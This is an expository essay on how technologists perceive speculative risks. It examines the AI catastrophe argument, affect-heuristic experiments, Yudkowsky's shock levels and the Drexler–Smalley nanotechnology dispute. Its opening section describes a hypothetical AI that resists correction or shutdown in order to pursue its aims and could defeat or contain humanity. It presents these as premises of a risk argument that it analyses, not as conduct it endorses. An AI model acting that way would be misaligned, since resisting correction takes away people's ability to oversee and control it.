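# Psychological Responses to Speculative Technology and the Reception of AI Catastrophe Arguments among Technologists

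## The catastrophe argument and the psychology of judging new risks

Technologists, the people who build, study or fund technology, spend much of their time on machines that do not exist yet. In recent decades they have had to decide what to think of molecular factories, minds copied into computers, and artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than any person. Some were delighted, some were frightened, some laughed, and a few made a point of staying calm. These reactions matter especially in the debate over whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, at worst an existential one, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People on both sides often attribute the other side's position to its feelings. Judging such explanations requires understanding the argument itself and some of what psychologists have learned since the 1970s about how people rate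 hazards.

### The argument and its critics

No single text holds the official version of the argument. Most versions share four premises:

1. People will build AI systems that outperform humans at the tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, persuasion and hacking.
2. The aims of some of these systems may differ from what their makers intended.
3. A system with such aims would have reason to resist correction, because correction would stop it from achieving them.
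4. It could succeed.

Together the premises make a catastrophe possible but not certain, and none of them requires a machine that is conscious or hates anyone. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith assigned a probability to each premise of a longer version, which makes it easier to see where a given critic stops agreeing. *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, by the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, also lays out the disagreements, as a dialogue between someone who sees no cause for worry and someone who does. Bengio is worried himself and wrote both parts, so the sceptic's case may not be the strongest available.

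Many sceptics deny that anyone will build such systems soon, or at all. Bengio's sceptic argues that current AI lacks fundamental pieces, and that when researchers solve one problem they often discover another. Bengio grants both points but replies that a great deal of money is going into the missing pieces, including reasoning and models of the world, and that these problems might be solved within years. He wrote this after GPT-4 came out, so anyone who raises the objection now needs an updated list of what is missing.

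The premise about aims rests on the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. A common objection is that a superhuman system would understand human needs and values, so telling it to do no harm would be enough. Bengio replies that a system may understand what people want and still not do it. He also doubts that the understanding would come so easily, and compares the problem to legislation, where lawmakers try to write down what they want from corporations and corporations keep finding loopholes. The objection somewhat weakens stories in which a machine takes a clumsy order too literally, but it doesn't apply to a machine that understands the order and pursues something else.

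The argument that AI systems would resist correction rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would share subgoals such as staying switched on. A system that proves theorems and one that sells shoes would both get less done if someone turned them off, so both have a reason to prevent it, even without a survival instinct. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists situational awareness as a precondition, meaning that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Critics tend to reply that machines have no intentions. Bengio answers that systems trained by reward (reinforcement learning) already pursue goals, and that programmers turned ChatGPT into a goal-directed agent with little effort. It is harder to say how persistently a system pursues its goal, which matters because a program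 that answers one question and stops has little to gain from staying on.

Whether such a system could succeed against human opposition is a separate question. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, holds that AI systems could defeat all of humanity combined if something directed them toward that goal. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he says he means literal defeat, in which AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. The same paper cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for a more specific route, in which an AI improves itself so fast that people have no time to react. Carlsmith puts less weight on that route, so showing that self-improvement would be slow would answer Yudkowsky but leave most of Carlsmith's argument intact. Other critics observe that humanity has survived plenty of dangerous technologies,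 or expect well-behaved AI systems to hold off the bad ones. Bengio accepts that good systems could help, but somebody would first have to know how to make them safe, which is the alignment problem again.

Some popular objections don't deny any of the premises. One is that nobody can write safety rules for a machine whose design is unknown, which concerns how to respond to the danger. Another is that AI will save more lives than it threatens. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that sorts opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records six chains from five speakers in which superintelligent AI rescues humanity from threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. These speakers could be right even if all four premises are true, because they are comparing one risk with another.

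Bengio also turns the dispute into arithmetic. He asks experts for four probabilities: that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford (A); that someone will then order it to do something catastrophic (B); that someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned (C); and that existing defences will hold anyway (D). The risk is then roughly

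P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The bracket is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent once A is true. With invented values of 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.8 for D, the risk is 4.4 per cent. Raising D to 0.98 lowers it to 0.44 per cent. Two people can thus agree on everything except the strength of human defences and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of ten. There is no record of past cases from which to calculate any of these values, so people have to judge them, and psychologists have found out a fair amount about how such judgements go wrong.

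### Heuristics, biases and motives

A heuristic is a quick rule of judgement that usually works. For example, people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This can lead them to overestimate how often planes crash, because newspapers report crashes but not safe landings. Psychologists call this kind of predictable error a bias. Motivated reasoning, by contrast, is weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants. An engineer who calls a reactor safe because no accident comes to mind is using a heuristic, but one who owns shares in the reactor and looks for flaws only in the worrying reports is engaging in motivated reasoning.

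Psychologists call the sense that a thing is good or bad "affect." In the affect heuristic, people use that sense to judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing. People who like a technology will then rate it useful and safe, and people who dislike it will rate it useless and dangerous. Yet usefulness and safety are different properties. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) argue that high risk tends to go with high benefit in the real world, because societies seldom tolerate things that are both dangerous and useless.

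They tested the idea in two experiments. In one, 54 first-year psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants, on seven-point scales. Twenty-eight students had 5.2 seconds per item, and the other 26 had no time limit. Time pressure leaves little room for weighing pros and cons, so the students under pressure should have relied more on how much they liked or disliked each item. For each item, the researchers correlated the risk and benefit ratings across students. The average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks the figures were −0.71 and 0.07, and for nuclear power they were −0.30 and −0.07.

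This evidence is suggestive, but weaker than the paper's fame suggests. The researchers also computed a correlation for each student across the items, leaving out cigarettes and solar power as extreme cases. The averages were then −0.45 and −0.33, and the difference only "approached significance", even though the test looked only for an effect in the predicted direction. The sample was also small, with 54 students.

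The other experiment bears more directly on arguments about technology. Students at the University of Oregon (the paper gives a total of 213, but the four groups it lists add up to 219) rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each text covered only one attribute. The text on the high benefits of nuclear power, for example, mentioned almost unlimited supply and freedom from imported oil, but not accidents or waste. A reader who judged risk and benefit separately would have had no reason to change the risk rating. Finucane and her co-authors expected it to fall anyway, because praise would make the technology more likeable.

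The average ratings mostly moved as predicted. After students read the text on the low risks of nuclear power, their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 and their average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02. Ratings moved against the prediction in only two of the twelve combinations of text and technology, both involving texts about low benefit. Individual students' ratings fit the prediction less often. The texts shifted the rating they addressed in only half of the 657 trials. In those trials, the other rating moved as predicted in 45 per cent of cases, did not change in 31 per cent and moved in the opposite direction in 23 per cent.

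In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the texts, but not the one with time pressure. Their preregistered study had 1,552 participants in the United States and Britain. The table gives the average change in the rating that the text did not address.

| What the text described | Rating it left alone | Predicted change | Average change (10-point scale) |
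|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Good news about benefits does lower judged risk, by a bit more than half a point, but bad news about benefits does not raise it. It is still unclear whether feelings cause this effect. Efendic and colleagues acknowledge that neither they nor the original team showed that affect links the text to the second rating. People may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", in which case the effect has more to do with how they interpret the words than with their emotions.

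### Dread and unfamiliarity

Paul Slovic, who worked on the affect experiments, had already spent years studying which features of a hazard make people rate it as risky. His article *Perception of risk* (1987) belongs to a line of studies in which people scored hazards on a list of qualities, which fell into two clusters. The first, dread, covers hazards that feel uncontrollable, kill many people at once, are likely to be fatal, and horrify people at a gut level. The second, unknown risk, covers hazards that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects, and poorly understood by science or by the people exposed to them.

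In 2013 Katherine Fox-Glassman and Elke Weber put the original 1978 questions to 75 Americans, who rated 30 activities and technologies. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) reports that the ranking by perceived risk had changed little in 35 years (a rank correlation of 0.83). Nuclear power scored 64 for perceived risk, behind handguns at 77 and ahead of motor vehicles at 50, although cars kill far more people. Nuclear power also ranked highest for dread, newness and being involuntary.

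Dread seems to matter more to perceived risk than unfamiliarity does, and to have mattered more in 2013 than in 1978. Unfamiliarity alone can have little effect. For example, raters thought food colouring's risks were the least understood by the people exposed to them, yet put it joint last for perceived risk, at 17. These findings are correlational, since nobody experimentally increased the dread a hazard evoked to test whether its perceived risk rose.

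The same data also give reason for caution about the affect heuristic. Across the 30 items, Fox-Glassman and Weber found no relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit. This may be partly because one group rated risks and another rated benefits, so no one person's liking for an item could influence both ratings. Finucane and colleagues cite the 1978 study as an example of an inverse relationship, while Fox-Glassman and Weber read it as having found none.

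### Why neither side can claim the psychologists

None of these studies included AI among the hazards, but people would probably perceive AI as high risk if they pictured it as the catastrophe argument describes it. In that scenario, the machine is beyond control, the deaths come all at once, nobody consented to the risk, nothing like it has happened before, and scientists disagree about it. These are nearly all the qualities associated with high perceived risk, so a critic can fairly suspect that some worried people are responding more to the imagined scenario than to the argument's premises.

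The same suspicion applies equally to people who dismiss the risk. A programmer who enjoys using AI, and mainly hears about benefits such as new medicines and saved labour, is regularly exposed to the kind of text that lowered judged risk in the experiments. People may also find an unfamiliar claim absurd before they have examined it. Nobody can remember a machine takeover, which makes one seem less likely, but vivid images from films and constant discussion make it seem more likely. Motives could bias people on both sides, since some own shares in AI companies and others have built careers on warning about AI. Bengio writes that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". If he means it, motivated reasoning should have led him to conclude that there is no need to worry.

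Findings that predict both overreaction and dismissal are not enough to determine which has occurred. That requires evidence about particular people, such as whether their estimate of the danger changes when they hear about the technology's benefits, or whether they lose money or friends by holding their view.

Even good evidence of this kind has limited use, because the cause of a belief does not settle whether it is true. Suppose a nervous airline passenger says the left engine is on fire. Her nerves may explain why she was watching the engine, but anyone with a view of it can check whether she is right. Her nerves do matter to someone in the aisle who has only her word for it, since she might have raised the alarm even without a fire. Much the same is true of debunking explanations of views about AI, in which critics cast doubt on a belief by explaining why people hold it. These explanations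 have little bearing on a premise that others can test for themselves. They matter more for a bare estimate, such as the chance that human defences would hold, because the listener is mostly relying on the judgement of the person who gives it. Dread can also be an appropriate response, since some of its ingredients, such as the number of people a hazard could kill at once and the lack of any means to control it, are good reasons to be afraid.

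## The scale of future shock levels, 1999

In 1970 the American futurist Alvin Toffler published *Future Shock*, a bestseller he wrote with his wife Heidi. The title was his name for the distress caused by too much change in too short a time. Toffler meant it as a diagnosis. Gioia, in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock*, quotes him calling it a "real sickness" and "the disease of change", and argues that the opposite of what he predicted happened. According to Gizmodo's *How can you tell if you are suffering from future shock*, no psychologists or sociologists study future shock as such. The phrase is still used, however. Cannon (2024), in *How to Conduct Future Shock*, applies it to the reaction of the filmmaker Tyler Perry, who cancelled an $800 million studio expansion after watching a demonstration of Sora, OpenAI's text-to-video program.

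Toffler wrote about people overwhelmed by changes that had already reached them, whereas members of the Extropians mailing list went looking for changes that might come later. Extropianism was an optimistic branch of transhumanism, the movement to take people beyond their biological limits through technology. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* counts about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over some eight years, on subjects including Mars, nanotechnology and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson all belonged to the list.

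One of their favourite subjects was the Singularity, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the upheaval that would follow. In September 1998 Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated it with Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist who had popularised the idea. Vinge thought a very rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome. He thought the second most likely was no Singularity at all, because people might never learn to manage such complex software. Hal Finney, a programmer, asked whether humans could understand anything about their successors, and pointed out that butterflies manage to avoid people without understanding them. Hanson doubted that faster computers would bring explosive growth. He argued that progress had sped up for a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had since become far faster without speeding it up much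 more.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 19, also took part. He later became one of the best-known advocates of the catastrophe argument, but at the time he was impatient for the Singularity. He had noticed that most people did not react to it the way his friends on the list did.

### The five levels

In 1999 Yudkowsky published a short web page that graded people by the most radical technology they could consider calmly. He called the grades shock levels, and enthusiasts shortened them to SL0, SL1 and so on.

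| Level | What a person can consider calmly | Typical people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The technology of everyday life | The average person, most journalists and politicians |
| 1 | Virtual reality, living to be a hundred, the frontier as technology magazines present it | Programmers, scientists, early adopters |
| 2 | Medical immortality, travel between planets, major genetic engineering | Science-fiction fans |
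| 3 | Nanotechnology, human-level AI, copying minds into computers | Extropians and other transhumanists |
| 4 | The Singularity, vastly superhuman intelligence, the end of life as people know it | Singularitarians, who want to bring the Singularity about |

The page was mainly advice on how to talk to people. Yudkowsky thought that an idea one level above the listener's own would arouse enthusiasm, and that an idea two levels above would produce either wild enthusiasm or disbelief. An idea three levels above would frighten the listener, and he joked that a speaker who went four levels above risked being burned at the stake. On this account, the reaction depends on how many levels separate the idea from the listener, so human-level AI should please a science-fiction fan and frighten a television presenter, even if both hear the same description.

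This prediction is testable, but Yudkowsky offered it as a rule of thumb, without a questionnaire or any data. It also fits poorly with Paul Slovic's finding, in his research on hazards, that dread and unfamiliarity are separate qualities. The scale puts both on one line, as if people stopped fearing things once they got used to them. They often do, but a person can know a technology very well and still dread it, as some nuclear engineers presumably do, and it is hard to say what level such a person is at.

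### Calm, fascination and belief

In October 2000 a member of a transhumanist mailing list suggested that Extropians and New Agers both scored high on the future shock scale, and that the New Agers merely lacked critical thinking. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, objected that he had meant to measure "what you could take in stride", not what people knew about. Someone at level 2 should be able to think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". He placed New Agers "somewhere around SL -3" because pyramids could still impress them.

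He conceded, however, that almost everyone now used the levels to describe what fascinated them, and that he should probably revise the page accordingly. This change matters because a high score could now describe either someone who is thrilled by the idea of uploaded minds or someone who finds it unexciting. The person who is thrilled has not taken the idea in stride, and the affect heuristic may also lead him to underrate the technology's risks. Someone who finds uploading unexciting is less exposed to that bias.

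The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, recommended the scale to its readers. It spoke of facing a level with "calm acceptance", but told readers they had probably found their level when lower ones seemed boring and higher ones looked "flaky". The test therefore mixed calm with interest and belief, since people are bored by ideas that don't interest them and call ideas flaky when they don't find them credible. These reactions don't always occur together. For example, a physicist may be calm about faster-than-light travel because she is sure nobody will ever build it.

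The institute also called the scale a key tool of "memetic engineering", the deliberate shaping of ideas so that they spread. It said that careful wording could move people up the levels and make level 4 ideas friendlier to newcomers. The futurist Anders Sandberg later gave related advice on introducing strange ideas gradually. This is sensible advice for teachers, because listeners are more likely to follow the argument if they learn about electronic implants that restore hearing before they learn about replacing a whole brain.

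But if rephrasing a description of the Singularity is enough to make people comfortable with it, their comfort is not evidence about whether the Singularity is likely or would go well. The discomfort of people who first heard a clumsy description is not evidence against it either. The Foresight Institute seems to have recognized part of this problem, because it warned readers that it did not endorse any level as "correct".

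### De Blanc's two futurists

Many users thought the higher levels were more correct. In *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, De Blanc accepted this, and also that careful thought and exposure to new ideas tend to move people up the scale. He argued that the two together are a sign of irrationality.

His argument depends on the rule that rational people cannot expect their own probability estimates to move in a particular direction. Suppose a woman gives nanotechnology a 20 per cent chance, but is confident that after a year of reading she will say 40 per cent. Then she already has a reason to say something close to 40 per cent today. New information may move her estimate up or down, but on average she should expect no change, whereas shock levels mostly go up.

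De Blanc's explanation is that people picture a single future when they should spread their probability over many. He imagined two futurists who ask which of four technologies people will develop in the next hundred years.

| Technology | Ignorant futurist | Knowledgeable futurist |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular manufacturing | 20% | 70% |
| Faster-than-light travel | 20% | 8% |
| Psychic powers | 20% | 1% |
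| Perpetual motion | 20% | 1% |
| Expected number of technologies | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The expected number is the sum of the probabilities, which is the same for both futurists. Averaged over all the futures they consider possible, they therefore expect equally radical change. But if each pictures only what is more likely than not, the ignorant futurist rounds every 20 per cent chance down to zero and foresees no new technology, while the knowledgeable one foresees molecular manufacturing. Other people then call the first "shock level 0" and the second "shock level 3", although the difference comes mostly from the rounding.

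A commenter calculated the probabilities of the possible outcomes, treating the four technologies as independent. The ignorant futurist should give a 41 per cent chance to none of them arriving, 41 per cent to exactly one, and about 18 per cent to two or more. For the knowledgeable futurist, the figures are roughly 27, 66 and 7 per cent. The ignorant futurist, though supposedly unimaginative, therefore gives more than twice as much probability to a very strange future in which several of the technologies exist.

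De Blanc chose the figures in the example so that the totals would match, but a real person might learn things that justified a higher total. Other commenters noted that the rule applies only to predictions about oneself. If Alice knows more than Bob, she can predict that his estimates will rise as he learns what she knows, and neither of them need be irrational. De Blanc also made an exception for level 4, which concerns the consequences of one powerful technology, superhuman intelligence, rather than the sum of many.

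Still, his point about picturing a single future also applies to the catastrophe argument. Someone who imagines only the most likely outcome will leave out a catastrophe whether its probability is 5 per cent or 40 per cent. Yoshua Bengio's method of multiplying probabilities avoids this mistake because people estimate numbers instead of picturing the future. A high shock level doesn't prevent the mistake. An enthusiast who pictures a wonderful Singularity in detail can forget the other possibilities as easily as a sceptic who pictures no Singularity.

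The most direct reply to de Blanc was that he had misread the scale, which grades emotions, not beliefs. One commenter gave the example of standing in front of cliffs every day for a month. He could confidently predict that he would end the month less afraid of heights without breaking any rule of probability, because his beliefs would not have changed. A former Singularitarian added that he could comfortably discuss any scenario, however wild, without believing that it would happen.

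This reply correctly describes what Yudkowsky meant, and his message of October 2000 supports it. But emotions and beliefs may be hard to separate in practice. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky describes trying to invent a future that was arguably better than the present and would shock him as much as possible. He valued science as public knowledge, so he imagined a society with no textbooks, where people considered it bad manners to talk about science in public, like giving away the end of a film. After spending time with this world, he began to think that getting rid of textbooks might really be a good idea. He had learned nothing new about textbooks, but had grown used to a world without them and come to like it.

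This is one man's recollection of a writing exercise, but it suggests that practice at not being shocked can change people's beliefs and desires as well as their feelings. In the same essay, Yudkowsky warned against the opposite error, "I shock you therefore I'm right", which he called one of the most annoying of all non-sequiturs.

### From hurrying the Singularity to fearing it

Yudkowsky's own history shows that a person's shock level is a poor guide to their hopes and fears. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out how to build a "seed AI", a program that would begin less intelligent than a human and redesign itself repeatedly, using each gain in intelligence to make the next. Volunteers would write its core as open-source software. Companies would adopt early versions to help their programmers, and the resulting industry would pay for further progress. Yudkowsky wanted the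 seed AI finished by 2010, preferably by 2005.

He was in a hurry partly because he was afraid. He thought nanotechnology was most likely to wipe out humanity, and he discussed that risk as a scheduling problem. His dates were an estimate of how soon AI would have to come to arrive before nanotechnology did. So, at the top of his own scale, he feared a level 3 technology and hoped a level 4 technology would save humanity from it.

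In the plan, Yudkowsky also expected a substantial part of the population to react badly, either because the Singularity contradicted their moral principles or because "they learned their reflex reactions from watching Star Trek". He thought his supporters should resist or evade the rules if governments tried to regulate AI. Ideally, the people most hostile to technology would be busy worrying about something else. He admitted that avoiding attention was probably impossible, since somebody would spread the idea of the Singularity even if he did not.

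In August 1999 another member of the Extropians list described the Singularity as a sea of turmoil that humans might not survive. Yudkowsky (1999) cheerfully disagreed in *Re: Singularity?*. He wrote that, given a worldwide network, some open-source seed AI code and a poorly secured nanotechnology laboratory, "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic." He added, "Or at least that's the idea." In his later writing, he treats the same speed as a reason for alarm because it leaves people no time to correct a mistake.

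Yudkowsky's emphasis began to change soon afterwards. In July 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute, which was supposed to build the seed AI. By 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI*, he was working on how to give such a machine benevolent goals. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in 2013 it published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where his biographical note calls him the foremost researcher on Friendly AI. By 2025 he had co-authored *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

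In 1999 he already believed that people could build a superhuman AI and that it would be extremely powerful. His plan ended with the AI reaching a level "where it can decide what to do next", and he thought that was a good place to stop. In autobiographical essays from 2008, he explained that he had expected a sufficiently intelligent mind to work out what was right and then do it. He later gave up that assumption, which was an important part of why he came to see the same machine as the greatest danger he knew of. He had been able to discuss superhuman intelligence calmly all along, so an observer could not have told from his shock level whether he welcomed or feared it.

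### What a community gains and loses by being hard to shock

People who are not shocked by a speculative technology can debate the claims made about it. In 1998, Hanson used evidence about economic growth to question the Singularity, a subject many economists would have found too odd to discuss. Yudkowsky later named a mailing list, SL4, after the top of the scale and kept it for people who already knew the basics. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list, as opposed to a "free speech" list, and said that it usually preferred advanced topics to rehashing the basics. Lists like these also gave the catastrophe argument an early audience that was willing to consider it.

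Basic questions are sometimes the important ones. A newcomer might ask, "Why would it do what you want?", which the 1999 plan had failed to answer. The SL4 chat page described the chat room, in contrast to the mailing list, as "sometimes newbie-friendly. (Sometimes.)" This was a joke, but people who feel unwelcome tend to leave, and those who stay are disproportionately people who already like the subject. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement from a group that was not self-selected. The selection could also be political. *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy* (2007), the blog of Dale Carrico, a critic of transhumanism, includes a reader's summary of Carrico's complaints about libertarian dogmatism and tribalism in the movement.

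Yudkowsky (1999) went further with another list, announced in April 1999 in *LIST: Singularitarians* and restricted to people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". Its charter excluded debate about whether a future was desirable in principle, and nearly all discussion of ethics. He called such questions "entirely legitimate" but sent them to the Extropians list, since the new list was for practical projects. As a result, anyone who doubted that the Singularity should be brought about had to say so outside the list where people were planning how to do it.

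The scale also gave its users an easy way to explain away disagreement. If a journalist was horrified by the Singularity, the obvious explanation was that he was at level 0 and the idea was at level 4. That might well be true, but he might still have a good objection. Yudkowsky's remark about Star Trek reflexes was the same kind of debunking explanation, and critics later used similar ones against him when he warned about AI.

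People can also be calm about a change they haven't understood and come to terms with. In *How technology has changed the world since I was young*, the economist Noah Smith suggests that people ward off future shock by playing down the changes they live through. He barely notices changes from year to year, and is stunned only when he looks back over decades. An Extropian who had read about superhuman AI every day for five years might have been calm because he had thought it through, or because he had stopped noticing how large a change it would be.

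Hanson made a related complaint about the 1998 debate, that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it would be or why they expected it. Discussions kept turning into lists of possibilities, and no single view received enough criticism for anyone to make progress. His readers would listen calmly to almost any scenario, but he could not get them to examine one long enough to find out whether it was true.

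## Fear and ridicule in the nanotechnology dispute, 1986 to 2004

In 1999 Yudkowsky feared that nanotechnology would destroy humanity before AI could save it. Eric Drexler had described the machine behind that fear, which he called an assembler, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), published while he was affiliated with MIT's AI laboratory. An assembler would be a machine of molecular size that held reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded where its designer wanted. Chemists normally mix substances and let the molecules collide at random. Drexler thought people could use assemblers to make almost anything with perfect precision and no pollution. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) lists near-immortality and the colonisation of the solar system among the things Drexler promised in the book.

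A single assembler would take a very long time to make anything large enough to see, so Drexler's assemblers would first make copies of themselves. If each copy takes 1,000 seconds, the number of machines doubles 36 times in ten hours, and one machine becomes more than 68 billion. Drexler calculated that the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two. The arithmetic assumes an endless supply of energy and raw material, so the danger depends on what the machines can use. Drexler worried about a replicator that could live off its natural surroundings, as bacteria do, and might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere "to dust in a matter of days".

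Enthusiasts used the name "grey goo problem" for the possibility that replicators could displace all other life. The name was meant to emphasise that the replicators could do this and still be worthless. They need not be grey or gooey, and they need no intelligence or ill will.

The book delighted many of its early readers. The chemist Richard Smalley, who later shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes, read it in 1991 and said it had started him on nanotechnology. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, enjoyed describing its wonders to people who had never heard of them. He then gave them homework to design a vampire using nanotechnology, with extra credit for an antidote. Joy later came to fear the machines the book described, while Smalley feared that talk of them would harm his field.

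### Joy's alarm and the replies to it

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long *Wired* essay that researchers later used as a test text, Joy (2000) warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He thought all three were dangerous because they could self-replicate. He wrote that "a bomb is blown up only once", whereas one engineered organism or tiny robot can become many.

Joy also worried about who would have access to the new technologies. Building nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information. He thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, and that companies would spread this knowledge because they were developing them for profit. A small group, or even one person, could then cause destruction on a scale that had once required a state.

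Drexler had proposed a defensive shield of nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere. Joy objected that the shield might attack the biosphere itself, as immune systems sometimes attack the body. He saw only one realistic alternative, which he called relinquishment. This meant ceasing to develop the most dangerous technologies and limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He cited as precedent the American decision to give up biological weapons and the international convention of 1972 that followed. The precedent is mixed, because the Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly kept a large weapons programme. Joy admitted that verifying relinquishment would be even harder for commercial technologies, since companies have secrets to protect.

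Joy's argument was weakest on whether anyone could build these machines. He expected computers a million times more powerful by 2030 and thought they would make intelligent robots possible, but didn't explain how anyone would program one. He also thought the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years", largely because the physicist Brosl Hasslacher had told him that circuits made from single molecules were now practical. But a molecular circuit is much simpler than a machine that copies itself, and no one built an assembler in those twenty years.

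Joy wrote openly about his feelings, so they can be compared with his reasons. In the 1980s Drexler's book had given him "a sense of calm", because a coming abundance relieved him of the pressure to solve so many problems himself. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. His unease began in 1998 in a hotel bar, where the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that people would become robots or merge with them. After Hasslacher's news the following summer, he reread Drexler's book and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers.

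That gap in his memory fits the affect heuristic, since the book had made him feel good about nanotechnology. He had not forgotten the dangers completely, because he had raised ethical worries at a nanotechnology conference in 1989. His later alarm is harder to explain by feeling alone. By his own account, he had known of the dangers for years without much distress and became alarmed after he revised his estimate of whether anyone could build the machines. He also mentions the Borg of *Star Trek* and a novel about an engineered plague, which may have made the danger more vivid.

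Some of the people Joy approached were calm. The computer designer Danny Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis may well have been right, but people can get used to a change that is bad for them. Others told Joy that experts had written about all this before. "I don't know where these people hide their fear", he wrote. He seemed to assume that they were afraid, but they may simply have found the argument unconvincing.

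John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how organisations take up technology, replied with a comparison to the 1950s, when futurists promised a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists foresaw nuclear apocalypse. Brown and Duguid thought such forecasters looked only at the technology and forgot the governments, courts, markets and protest movements that redirect it. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a technology's course as fixed, but it is less reassuring about grey goo, because institutions usually need time to notice and correct a harm, and Drexler's replicators would leave them only days.

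Kurzweil accepted much more of the danger. Joy quotes him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", a grim estimate from someone known for optimism. But Kurzweil rejected broad relinquishment. He argued that only a totalitarian government could enforce it, and that the work would otherwise move underground, into less responsible hands. He preferred narrow restrictions, such as a ban on machines that can replicate in the natural environment, and more work on defences.

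### Drexler and Smalley

By 2000 the word "nanotechnology" had two meanings, as Keiper explained in *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (2003). Drexler's followers used it to mean assemblers, while most scientists in the field used it to mean research on very small structures, such as the carbon nanotubes that Smalley studied. Smalley was also a leading advocate of a national research programme in mainstream nanotechnology.

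Richard Smalley argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that assemblers were physically impossible. A chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, and he thought an assembler would need a finger to control each of them. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space, and they would be too sticky because an atom would bond to the finger holding it. He wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers", as quoted by the Foresight Institute.

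Drexler answered in a 2003 open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed that December with three further letters, two by Smalley and one by Drexler. In the open letter, he wrote that he had never proposed the fingers Smalley described. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines that carry out and direct chemistry in cells, do not have them, and assemblers would not need them. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so a machine can position the whole molecule without gripping each atom. This answers the objection as Smalley first put it.

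Smalley then argued that assemblers that worked like enzymes would need water, and that enzymes in water cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. Assemblers that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody knew how to do. Drexler replied that his factories would contain "no enzymes, no living cells, no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Computers would control conveyors and positioning devices, which would assemble small parts into larger ones. Chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site, he argued, could do some of what water does for an enzyme, and keeping molecules apart until they were needed would prevent most unwanted reactions. He added that skilled chemists already made metals, semiconductors and diamond by other methods.

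Smalley's best objection came in his last letter. He agreed that a robot arm could make two molecules react by pushing them together, but said that the result would usually be the wrong one, because the right reaction requires many atoms to move together along a particular path. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. Drexler had said that engineers could choose different conditions or a different product when a reaction failed, and had referred readers to the calculations in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, but this does not show how many reactions would work reliably. Smalley had the last word, so Drexler could not reply in the magazine. Smalley also claimed that Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy showed he implicitly agreed that the idea could not work, but the lack of a working design does not prove the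 idea impossible, though it is a reason to doubt it.

Smalley's last complaint was about the effect on children. Before he spoke to about 700 school students near Houston, their schools had asked them for essays on "Why I Am a Nanogeek", and he read the best 30. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children", he told Drexler, and he promised that there would be no such monster.

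Drexler could not answer this charge in the exchange either, though his first letter had answered a version of it that concerned adults. He thought Smalley feared that warnings about the long term would hurt funding for current research. He replied that the danger of abuse made research by the United States and its allies more urgent, and that calming the public with false claims of impossibility would eventually cause a backlash. Kurzweil (2003) likewise predicted in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* that denying both the promise and the peril would backfire.

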